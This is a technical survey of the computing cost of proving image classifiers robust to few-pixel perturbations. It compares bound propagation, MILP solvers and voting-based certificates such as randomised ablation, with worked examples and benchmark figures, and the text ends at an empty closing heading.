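# The computational cost of certifying neural networks against sparse input perturbations

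## What is certified, and what the running time consists of

Robustness certification means proving that no change of a specified kind to a neural network's input alters its prediction. Most work considers changes that may affect every pixel of an image, but only slightly. Sparse perturbations instead change at most t pixels, where t is a small number such as three or five, but each of those pixels may take any value, so a black pixel can turn white.

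Interest in sparse perturbations comes from successful attacks. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for single-pixel changes that make a network misclassify an image. They used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a pool of candidates and recombines the better ones, and that needs no knowledge of the network's inner workings. They found such a change for 68.36% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and for 16.04% of the test images in the much larger ImageNet. The remaining images may still be vulnerable, since a better search might succeed. A proof could establish whether they are, but the obstacle to getting one is computing time.

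### The attack and the property

An image classifier takes an image with v pixels and returns a score for each class. Its prediction, or label, is the class with the highest score. Images in MNIST, the standard small test set of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 grey pixels, so v = 784. Each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In a few-pixel attack, an attacker tries to change the label by giving at most t pixels any new values in that range.

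The sparse ball around an original image x̄ is the set of images an attacker can produce by changing at most t pixels, where t is the pixel budget. It is also called the ℓ0-ball, after the ℓ0 "norm", which counts changed entries and ignores the size of the changes. A network is locally robust at x̄ for budget t if it gives every image in the ball the same label as x̄. This property concerns one image at a time. The shared label can be wrong, so experimenters usually discard misclassified images before they start.

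Certifiers work with margins, each of which is the predicted class's score minus another class's score. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as every margin staying above zero everywhere in the ball. With ten classes, there are nine margins to bound.

In a toy example, an image has three grey pixels, all at 0.5, and a two-class network has the margin x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ + 0.4, which is 1.4 on this image. An attacker who can change one pixel can lower the margin by 0.5 (pixel 1 to black), by 1.0 (pixel 2 to black) or by 0.5 (pixel 3 to white). The worst of these leaves a margin of 0.4, so the network is robust at t = 1. An attacker who can change two pixels can change pixel 2 and either of the others, which lowers the margin to −0.1 and flips the label. Changing pixels 1 and 3 leaves the margin at 0.4, so a certifier that checked only that pair would wrongly declare the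 network robust at t = 2. A proof therefore has to account for every pair.

For colour images, the budget can limit either the number of pixels changed or the number of input values changed. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three channels each (red, green and blue), which makes 1,024 pixels but 3,072 input values. Under the pixel-wise definition, an attacker may change all three channels of each chosen pixel, so a budget of three allows changes to nine input values. Under the entry-wise definition, the same budget allows changes to three values, which may be in three different pixels. The pixel-wise ball is larger, since any t values lie in at most t pixels. A pixel-wise proof therefore covers the entry-wise attack with the same budget, but not the other way round. Deng and colleagues could not use a leading sparse attack to screen their CIFAR-10 images because its budget is measured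 in entries and their certifier's is measured in pixels. The two definitions coincide for grey images. From here on, t is always a number of pixels.

### Complete and incomplete certifiers

A certifier, or verifier, is a program that tries to prove a property like this one. It must be sound, meaning that the property holds whenever it reports a proof. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between complete certifiers, which always either prove robustness or produce a counterexample, and incomplete ones, which decide some cases and leave the others unknown. An "unknown" result is not evidence of an attack. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) treats it as a possible false alarm, in which the bounds allow a wrong label that no actual input produces.

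A complete certifier is guaranteed to reach an answer, but not within any particular time. The exact problem is NP-complete even when the network's only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and exact methods scale poorly to large networks. Experimenters therefore run complete certifiers under a time limit, often hours per image, and a run that reaches the limit ends without proving whether the network is robust.

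In practice the two kinds are used together, with fast incomplete bounds settling most cases and slower exact methods handling the rest. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the general method, branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into subproblems where the bounds are too loose, bounds each of those, and repeats until every subproblem is proved or one yields a counterexample. Calzone, presented in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023), was, as far as its makers knew, the first sound and complete verifier for few-pixel attacks. It builds on an existing certifier for boxes. The baseline they compared it with used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an exact and usually slow method, and already failed to scale at t = 3.

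### Linear bounds over a box

The fast, incomplete part of these programs is linear bound propagation, which in its simplest form needs a simple set of inputs. One such set is the box neighbourhood of a block of k pixels, which contains every image in which those pixels take any values in their ranges and all other pixels keep their original values. A query is one call that bounds the network's outputs over a set of this sort.

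A typical network alternates affine layers, which compute weighted sums plus a constant, with activations such as the ReLU. Affine layers cause no error, because a linear function of weighted sums is still linear. The method loses precision at the activations, where it has to enclose a nonlinear function between two linear ones, called its relaxation.

To bound a margin from below, the program starts at the output, where the margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. It replaces each value by its lower linear function where the weight is positive, and by its upper one where the weight is negative. Either swap can only push the total down, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The program then rewrites that result in terms of the layer before, and repeats the step until only pixels remain. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable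 Certified Robustness and Beyond*, liken this backward pass to backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, except that bounds travel through the network in place of gradients. At the input the program holds one weight wᵢ for each pixel value and a constant c, with a guarantee:

margin(x) ≥ Σ wᵢxᵢ + c, for every x in the box.

What remains is to turn the linear function into a number, by minimising it over the input set. Xu and colleagues call this step concretisation. Over a box it is easy, since the pixels do not constrain one another. Each pixel in the block goes to the bottom of its range if its weight is positive and to the top if its weight is negative. If pixel i ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ and B is the block, then

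minimum over the box = Σ wᵢx̄ᵢ + c + Σ over i in B of min( wᵢ(aᵢ − x̄ᵢ), wᵢ(bᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ).

The first terms give the value at the original image. The last sum adds up the most that each free pixel can reduce that value. In a colour image, the sign rule applies to each channel separately. If the minimum is above zero for all nine margins, no image in the box has a different label.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives an example with three inputs that range from −1 to 1. The original input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and one neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which equals 3.95 at that input. Changing the three inputs within their range can lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively, so the minimum over the whole box is 3.95 − 15.95 = −12.

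That minimum is exact, because the input (−1, 1, −1) attains it. The looseness of a query over a box comes from the relaxations. The relaxation of a ReLU depends on the interval in which its input can lie. To find these intervals, the program has to concretise at every intermediate layer before it reaches the margins, so a single query contains many concretisations. A wider box gives wider intervals and therefore looser relaxations, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. As a result, the bounds can fail to certify a large block even when the network is safe on it.

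### The sparse ball as a union of boxes

The sparse ball is not convex, so it is not a box. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) Suppose t = 1, so only one pixel may change, and the original image is black. The ball contains an image with pixel 1 white and another with pixel 2 white. The image halfway between them has both pixels grey, so it differs from the original in two pixels and is outside the ball. The more familiar balls, in which every pixel may change a little, are convex, and a single query can cover an entire ball.

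The smallest box that encloses the sparse ball contains every possible image, because any pixel may be among the t that change, so every pixel must be allowed its full range. As Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen observe, a network is robust on that box only if it gives all images the same label. For any other network, trying to certify the ball by certifying the box will fail, however tight the bounds are.

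Splitting the sparse ball into boxes does work. Once the t pixels that may change are chosen, the reachable images form an ordinary box with t free pixels, and the sparse ball is the union of all these boxes. Images with fewer than t changes lie in several of them. In the three-input example with t = 2 there are three boxes. Freeing inputs 1 and 2 gives a minimum of −0.45, freeing 1 and 3 gives −9, and freeing 2 and 3 gives −10.6. The lowest, −10.6, is the neuron's true minimum over the sparse ball, noticeably tighter than the bound of −12 from the enclosing box.

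Three boxes are quick to check, but in general there are C(v,t) boxes, one for each way to choose t pixels out of v. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, that is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets at t = 4, 2.4 × 10¹² at t = 5 and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ at t = 6. Going from four pixels to five multiplies the count by 156, and going from five to six multiplies it by another 130. The count also grows with image size. At t = 3, it is 8.0 × 10⁷ for MNIST and 1.8 × 10⁸ for CIFAR-10.

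### The cost of a proof

The time to certify one image is then, to a good approximation,

running time ≈ (number of queries × time per query) ÷ number of processors + time spent in the exact solver.

We can divide by the number of processors because queries on different blocks are independent. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report that running time falls roughly linearly as they add graphics processors (GPUs). The number of queries includes failed ones. If the bounds fail on a box with only t free pixels, no smaller block could replace it, so the exact solver is used.

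Plain enumeration, with one query for each t-pixel set, gives a baseline. Assume that one query takes 16 milliseconds and that eight GPUs share the work, as many as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used in their experiments. At that speed the 1.6 × 10¹⁰ queries for t = 4 take

1.56 × 10¹⁰ × 0.016 s ÷ 8 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁷ s,

or about a year for a single image. The same sum gives ten minutes at t = 2, 44 hours at t = 3, some 150 years at t = 5 and 20,000 years at t = 6. It is an optimistic sum, too, since it assumes that every query succeeds and the exact solver never has to run. An image on which the network is not robust may cost far less, because the program can stop at the first counterexample. A proof of robustness allows no such early exit.

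There are three ways to bring the figure down: cheaper queries, queries that cover more pixel sets, and tighter bounds that fail less often.

Total running time falls in proportion to the time per query, so doubling the query speed would cut a year to six months. Finishing the t = 4 enumeration within five hours would require queries about 1,700 times faster, or nearly 14,000 GPUs instead of eight. Individual queries can still be made faster. Xu and colleagues, for example, point out that running the full backward pass for every intermediate layer takes a lot of computation, and that a cruder method can supply the intervals for those layers while the backward pass handles only the output.

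Queries that cover more sets save much more time. If the network is safe when all 34 pixels in a block vary freely, it is safe for each of the 46,376 ways to choose four of them, so one successful query on the block replaces 46,376 queries in the enumeration. But the incomplete certifier's analysis is looser on a wider box, and its success rate, the share of blocks of a given size that it proves safe, tends to drop as blocks grow. The time spent on a failed query is wasted, and the program then has to replace the block with smaller ones that together cover the same t-pixel sets, a step known as refinement.

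Tighter bounds can reduce the running time by raising that success rate. They let the program start with larger blocks and call the exact solver less often. Even if the bounds failed on only one box in a million in the enumeration at t = 4, the solver would have to handle over 15,000 boxes. At ten seconds each (a figure chosen only for illustration), that would add 43 hours of solver time. But tighter bounds usually take longer to compute for each query. Leaving the exact solver aside, a bound that takes twice as long to compute saves time only if it removes more than half of the queries.

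## Exact solvers and linear relaxations, 2017 to 2021: what a tighter bound costs

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If we know whether each neuron's input is positive or negative, the network reduces to one linear function. Finding its smallest margin over a box is then a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. But within a box, some neurons' inputs can usually take either sign, and n such neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. A certifier can search through these combinations for an exact answer, or use a relaxation, which gives looser bounds.

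### Why the exact problem is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found that solvers that simply enumerate the sign combinations reach the exponential worst case in practice, so they can handle only very small networks. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so almost certainly no method is fast on every network.

Their proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause at once. In the network, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable enters as 1 − x. One ReLU then evaluates a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

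y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This gives 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output neuron adds up these values for all the clauses, and the sum can reach the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution. A program that quickly decided whether the sum can reach that number would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The proof also has to exclude network inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The test that Katz and colleagues print for this accepts values in the middle of that range. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero fixes the problem, because the expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

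The theorem concerns the worst case, and its hard examples need one free input per logical variable, so a box with four free pixels may be far easier to verify. Reluplex, the solver in the same paper, lets ReLU constraints be violated temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and only occasionally has to split on a neuron's sign. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

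### Encoding a network as a MILP

A MILP is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use such variables only where a neuron's sign is open. Write z for a neuron's input and h = max(0, z) for its output, and suppose that z stays between l and u over the set of inputs. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on, and h = z. If u ≤ 0 it is always off, and h = 0. An undecided neuron, with l < 0 < u, gets a binary variable s and four inequalities:

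h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

These constraints force h = 0 when s = 0 and h = z when s = 1. The affine layers are encoded as linear equations. The solver then looks for an input that the network misclassifies, and if it proves that none exists, the network is robust. It searches by branching on the binary variables and solving a linear program at each step, so in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons.

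Solving time depends much less on the total number of neurons than on how many are undecided. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs but different training, and let every pixel change by up to 0.1. The network with 121 undecided neurons on average took 3.5 seconds per image on eight processor cores, and the one with 546 took 136 seconds. A larger network with 48,064 ReLUs, of which 312 were undecided, took 46 seconds.

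Good values of l and u are therefore worth some effort. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with a cruder symmetric pair, −M and M, the mean time on the fastest of these networks rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

The sparse ball fits the same framework, because the encoding accepts any union of polyhedra and the ball is a union of boxes. Tjeng and colleagues only treat attacks that limit the size of the changes, but a pixel budget takes just one more binary variable qᵢ per pixel. If pixel i has the original value x̄ᵢ and ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ, the constraints are

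x̄ᵢ + qᵢ(aᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ≤ xᵢ ≤ x̄ᵢ + qᵢ(bᵢ − x̄ᵢ) for every pixel, and Σ qᵢ ≤ t.

A pixel keeps its original value when qᵢ = 0 and can take any value in its range when qᵢ = 1. In a colour image, the three channels of a pixel share one qᵢ.

This replaces all C(v,t) boxes with a single problem, but that problem is hard to solve. An MNIST image adds 784 binary variables. The intervals [l, u] must also hold for every choice of pixels at once, so they are at least as wide as for any single t-pixel box, and more neurons are undecided. Whenever the solver relaxes the whole-number condition, it allows images outside the ball, such as one with six pixels changed halfway instead of three changed completely.

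Running the solver on each box separately is also impractical, because at 3.5 seconds per box, the 1.6 × 10¹⁰ four-pixel boxes of one MNIST image would take about 1,700 years. FocusBranch, the 2026 certifier by Deng and colleagues, uses Tjeng's formulation only for the smallest sets on which its bounds fail.

### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

If we let s take any value between 0 and 1, the MILP becomes a linear program. Eliminating s from the four inequalities leaves three:

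h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, these constraints enclose a triangle whose upper side joins the two ends of the ReLU's curve. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the curve, so no convex relaxation applied to one neuron at a time can be tighter.

Linear bound propagation needs a single linear function on each side, so it has to give up one of the two lower sides. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, and DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, keep the same upper line and use a lower line through the origin:

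αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 otherwise.

Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. This choice makes the area between the two lines as small as possible.

Suppose that z ranges from −1 to 3. The upper line is 0.75z + 0.75, and the lower line is z, since 3 is greater than |−1|. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line gives 0.75. At z = −1 the true output is also 0, but the lower line gives −1. In general, for z between l and u, the upper line's error is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). Doubling both ends of the interval doubles this error, so freeing more pixels loosens the bounds by widening the interval.

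### One bound through two layers

A small network shows how errors in one layer affect the next. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer has two neurons with inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The second layer has one neuron, with input z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 2.5, and the margin is 0.4 − h₃.

The sum h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, so z₃ is at most −0.5. The last neuron is therefore always off and the margin is always 0.4, which a certifier has to derive from bounds.

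Interval arithmetic, the method that requires the least computation, passes only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so h₁ and h₂ are each at most 2, their sum is at most 4, and z₃ is at most 1.5. The margin could then be as low as −1.1. This bound is too loose because interval arithmetic does not track that z₁ and z₂ both depend on x₂. They cannot both be 2 for the same input, since z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

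CROWN keeps track of the inputs. The upper line for both neurons is 0.5z + 1, so

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. It is still 1 too high, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 each line lies 0.5 above its ReLU. The computed range of z₃ is therefore −2.5 to 0.5. The neuron is actually always off, but this range includes positive values, so CROWN has to treat it as undecided and relax it as well. The upper line for h₃ is (z₃ + 2.5)/6, which reaches 0.5, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.1. The proof fails entirely because of errors two steps earlier. In a deep network, thousands of neurons pass on errors of this kind.

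### From interval arithmetic to MILP

For a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons each, interval arithmetic takes on the order of Ln² multiplications. The CROWN backward pass takes on the order of L²n³ if it computes the intervals for every layer, because it carries n linear functions back from each layer through all earlier ones. But this work consists of large matrix products, which graphics processors handle well.

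The next improvement is to choose better slopes α. Take a single neuron whose input x ranges from −1 to 1, and the margin max(0, x) − 0.5x + 0.3. Its true minimum is 0.3, at x = 0. With α = 0, the lower bound on the margin is −0.5x + 0.3, which falls to −0.2 at x = 1. With α = 1, it is 0.5x + 0.3, which falls to −0.2 at x = −1. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound equals the true minimum of 0.3. α-CROWN, from 2021, finds such slopes by gradient ascent. It computes the bound and how it changes with each α, adjusts the slopes, and repeats. It tunes the bounds of intermediate layers and of the output together, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each step needs a new bound and its gradient, so twenty steps take at least twenty times as much computation as one CROWN pass.

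Linear programming gives a similarly tight bound by keeping both lower sides of the triangle. If the intervals [l, u] stay fixed, the best slopes and the linear program give the same bound, by linear programming duality. Computing the intervals with linear programming as well requires solving two linear programs for every neuron, one for each endpoint. In the two-layer network, neither method improves the bound of −0.1, because the error comes from the upper lines, which are the same in all of these relaxations.

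To get past that, a certifier has to split on a neuron's sign. In the half where z₁ ≤ 0, h₁ is zero, so z₃ is at most −0.5 and the proof succeeds. In the half where z₁ ≥ 0, h₁ equals z₁, but h₂ still needs its relaxation and z₃ can still reach 0.5. Splitting this half on z₂ settles both remaining cases. The full proof takes five bound computations, compared with one for CROWN alone, and with m undecided neurons it could take up to 2ᵐ subproblems.

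Ordinary bound propagation cannot make full use of a split, because it minimises over the whole box even when a subproblem covers only part of it. β-CROWN, also from 2021, corrects this with a penalty term. For example, if the bound at the input is 1 − x₁ − x₂ and the subproblem requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the bound is at least 1 within the subproblem, but its minimum over the box is −1. Adding β(x₁ + x₂) with β ≥ 0 never raises the function inside the subproblem, so the minimum over the box remains a valid lower bound there. At β = 1 the function equals 1 everywhere, so the minimum rises to 1. β-CROWN tunes β by gradient steps, as it does the slopes.

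| Method | Cost | Bound in the one-neuron example | Bound in the two-layer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | about Ln² | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | about L²n³ | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| α-CROWN | at least one CROWN pass per gradient step | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Linear programming | two linear programs per neuron | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| β-CROWN with splitting | up to 2ᵐ subproblems | 0.3 | 0.4 |
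| MILP | exponential in m at worst | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The loss of tightness can be large on real networks. Tjeng and colleagues looked for the smallest change, applied to all pixels, that flips an image's label in small MNIST networks without robust training. The best bound from the incomplete methods they compared was less than half the true value.

### The exchange rule

The earlier rule for a bound that takes twice as long holds for any price. If a cheap bound needs N queries to cover the sparse ball, and a tighter one that costs r times as much per query needs N′, the tighter bound is faster overall only if

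N / N′ > r.

This requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because the number of pixel sets in a block rises steeply with its size. A 41-pixel block contains 101,270 four-pixel sets, more than twice as many as the 34-pixel block in the earlier example. If a bound takes twice as much computation but succeeds on 41-pixel blocks as often as the faster bound does on 34-pixel blocks, the total computation is about the same or slightly lower. Twenty steps of slope optimisation would take at least twenty times the computation, so the blocks would have to grow to about 71 pixels. (Both figures assume that the larger blocks overlap no more than the smaller ones.) The blocks must grow more when the perturbation budget is smaller. For t = 2, a bound that takes twice the computation needs 48-pixel blocks.

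Tighter bounds are more worthwhile when they avoid calls to the exact solver. If a query takes 16 milliseconds and a solver call takes ten seconds, as in the earlier illustration, avoiding one call saves as much time as avoiding 625 queries. A tighter bound can therefore reduce the total time even when it barely reduces the number of queries, provided that enough of the smallest sets would otherwise go to the solver.

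A certifier can also try a faster bound first and use a slower, tighter one only if the first fails. Tjeng and colleagues do this for individual neurons, starting with interval arithmetic and solving a linear program only if the neuron's sign is still undetermined. This cut the mean time per image to 3.5 seconds, from 7.8 seconds when solving linear programs from the start, and did not lengthen the solver's search.

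The same idea shows when to retry a failed block with a tighter bound. If refining the block would take 30 further queries and the retry takes as much computation as five, retrying saves computation on average when it succeeds more than one time in six. Deng and colleagues leave their slopes fixed, and point out that optimising them could tighten every bound, with extra computation for each one. Whether this would reduce the total computation on sparse balls depends on success rates, which vary with the network and the image.

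### Speed and the number of problems solved

Comparisons on ordinary robustness problems show that a certifier's speed can be a poor guide to how many problems it solves. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran eight complete certifiers on 79 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images per network and an hour for each attempt. In the main experiment, every pixel could change by up to 0.012. They used default settings, as a typical user would.

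No certifier was best in every case. The five certifiers that run on CPUs together solved 1,913 of the 2,500 MNIST problems with ReLU networks, but only 42 were solved by all five. On CIFAR-10, no problem was solved by all five.

The reported mean times cover every problem that at least one of the five solved, and count each failure as a full hour. They therefore mostly reflect the number of failures. Subtracting those hours gives the time per solved problem, which looks quite different:

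| Certifier | MNIST problems solved | Reported mean time (s) | Time per solved problem (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 263 | 52 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 389 | 98 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 1,801 | 162 |
| Neurify | 871 | 1,964 | 7 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 3,241 | 1,682 |

Neurify was by far the fastest on the problems it solved, but it solved fewer than half as many as VeriNet. Easy problems explain its speed only partly. König and colleagues also measured how many fewer problems the certifiers would solve as a group if one were removed, and on MNIST removing Neurify caused the largest loss. They conclude that running several certifiers in parallel can be more efficient than using only the best one.

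Three further certifiers in the study use graphics processors. Together they solved 2,308 of the MNIST problems and 2,364 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems, compared with 972 on CIFAR-10 for the other five. Most of the additional CIFAR-10 problems were solved by finding counterexamples, while proofs of robustness rose from 26 to 102. König and colleagues point out that running times are hard to compare between the two groups, because one query occupies a whole graphics processor, while an ordinary processor can run a separate query on each core.

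The annual competition VNN-COMP measures how well tools perform when their own developers tune them. In the 2025 edition, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost 150. Tools earned no extra points for finishing well before the time limit, so the ranking is a poor guide to how long a query takes. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, came first with 2,575 solved problems in the main track. NeuralSAT solved 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation on graphics processors, combined with branch-and-bound. α,β-CROWN still switches to a MILP for some smaller networks, after α-CROWN has tightened the intervals.

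None of the competition problems that Kaulen and colleagues describe involves a sparse ball. The closest is a set of problems for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, in which the number of changed pixels ranges from one to all of them. But the designer picked the pixels at random in advance, so each problem covers a single box and the certifier does not have to consider other choices of pixels. The competition's file format allows a problem to list several boxes, but a sparse ball around a single MNIST image at t = 4 would require 1.6 × 10¹⁰ of them.

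## Certificates by majority vote, from 2020: moving the cost to prediction time

The certifiers described so far leave the trained network unchanged. Another approach changes the classifier so that it runs a network on many partial copies of the image and returns the label with the most votes. A few changed pixels can affect only a limited share of the copies, so a large enough majority proves that the prediction is robust. This proof doesn't require relaxing ReLUs or enumerating sets of pixels.

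### Voting on random pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019) introduced the standard version, randomised ablation, in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Each copy keeps K randomly chosen pixels and erases the rest. The network receives a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and an erased pixel as (0, 0), so that an erased pixel differs from every shade, including black. Levine and Feizi train the network on such copies. The voting classifier returns the label that the network gives most often over all possible choices of K pixels.

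Suppose an attacker changes t pixels. A copy that keeps none of them is the same as before the attack, so the network gives it the same label. Of the C(v,K) possible copies, C(v−t,K) avoid all the changed pixels. The share of copies that the attacker can influence is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(v−t,K) / C(v,K).

Changing t pixels can raise or lower any label's share of the vote by at most Δ. If the winning label has a share p, and p − Δ is above 0.5, that label keeps its majority after any t-pixel change. Δ is the same for every choice of t pixels, so one calculation covers all C(v,t) choices.

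For an MNIST image with v = 784, K = 45 and t = 8, the ratio simplifies to a product with one factor for each changed pixel:

739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.622.

So Δ is about 0.378, and the winner needs more than 87.8% of the vote. Δ is only 0.057 for one changed pixel, but it passes 0.5 at t = 12, so with K = 45 even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than 11 pixels. Keeping fewer pixels lowers Δ, but the network then sees less of the image. On MNIST, accuracy is 74.9% at K = 10 and 98.8% at K = 100, but the median certified budget at K = 100 is only 4 pixels.

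There are more than 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from a sample. They use 1,000 copies to find the winner and another 10,000 to compute a lower bound on its share that holds with 95% confidence. With 10,000 copies, the sampling error is small. The winner needs about 88.4% of the votes to certify t = 8, whereas it would need 94% with only 100 copies. The precision depends on the number of copies, not on v or t. One sample also works for every budget, because the program can raise t until p − Δ no longer exceeds 0.5.

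| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certified t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 |

Misclassified images count as failures in the medians, so at least half of all test images are correctly classified and certified for the budget shown. These budgets are large, and the method works on ImageNet, but accuracy drops by about 15 percentage points on both sets of colour images. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that a certificate for ImageNet took 16 seconds on four GPUs.

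Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that this kind of certificate is almost the best possible using only the vote shares. For any larger budget, an attacker can flip or tie the vote of some network with the same shares. A better certificate would have to use information about the network itself, as bound propagation does.

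They also estimated the runner-up's share of the votes separately, whereas Levine and Feizi had assumed that all remaining votes go to a single rival. An image is then certified if the winner's lead exceeds 2Δ. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, this raised the proportion of CIFAR-10 images certified at t = 5 from 61.0% to 63.6%.

### Voting on fixed parts of the image

Sampling is unnecessary if the input features are divided into fixed, non-overlapping parts. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) splits the features into 2t + 1 such parts and trains a decision tree on each. An attacker who changes t features can affect at most t trees, so a majority is unaffected.

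Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) applied the idea to images in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, using an ensemble of T small networks. Each network receives only its own set of pixels, spread evenly across the image. With T = 60 on MNIST, each network gets about 13 pixels. Changing one pixel affects at most one network. At worst, it moves that network's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The certified budget is therefore half the lead, rounded down. If 40 networks vote for "3" and 15 for "8", the lead is 25, and the label stays "3" when any 12 pixels change.

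In that example, the other five votes do not help the winner. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore add a run-off, in which every network chooses between the two leading labels. This raised the median certified budget from 9 pixels to 12 on MNIST, and from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10. They compared the result with Jia's version of randomised ablation on a single consumer GPU, with both methods tuned for the highest median budget:

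| | MNIST, random pixels | MNIST, fixed parts | CIFAR-10, random pixels | CIFAR-10, fixed parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median certified t | 10 | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Accuracy | 93.1% | 87.2% | 64.7% | 62.4% |
| Network passes per certificate | 100,000 | 60 | 100,000 | 115 |
| Time per certificate | 0.68 s | 0.0029 s | 5.4 s | 0.0073 s |

Fixed parts are 235 times faster than random pixels on MNIST and 743 times faster on CIFAR-10. Much of that gap comes from the 100,000 copies used for random pixels. With the 11,000 that Levine and Feizi used, it would shrink to roughly 26 and 80 times. Fixed parts can also be more accurate than random pixels, reaching 96.1% on MNIST and 75.0% on CIFAR-10 at a median budget of 10 pixels. The main extra computation is in training, which takes about ten times as long on one machine at these values of T.

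One can also train a single network and show it each fixed part in turn. Levine and Feizi did this on ImageNet with 100 parts, and needed 0.13 seconds per image on one GPU. The budgets were somewhat smaller than with random pixels. One reason is that changed pixels in separate parts each spoil a different vote, whereas a random copy may contain several of them and still counts as only one vote. For example, 12 changed pixels can spoil 20% of the votes with 60 parts, but 18.3% with random copies of 13 pixels each.

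The gain from removing the sampling error can outweigh this loss. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), which covers attacks confined to a small square, replaced random samples with every possible position of a fixed-width strip. This raised certified accuracy by about six percentage points on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10.

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, avoid voting. Their classifier assigns labels using boxes in the space of images. To move an image into a box, an attacker must change every pixel whose value falls outside it, so the distance to the box is easy to compute by counting those pixels. They report better certificates than the voting methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

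### How this differs from verifying an ordinary network

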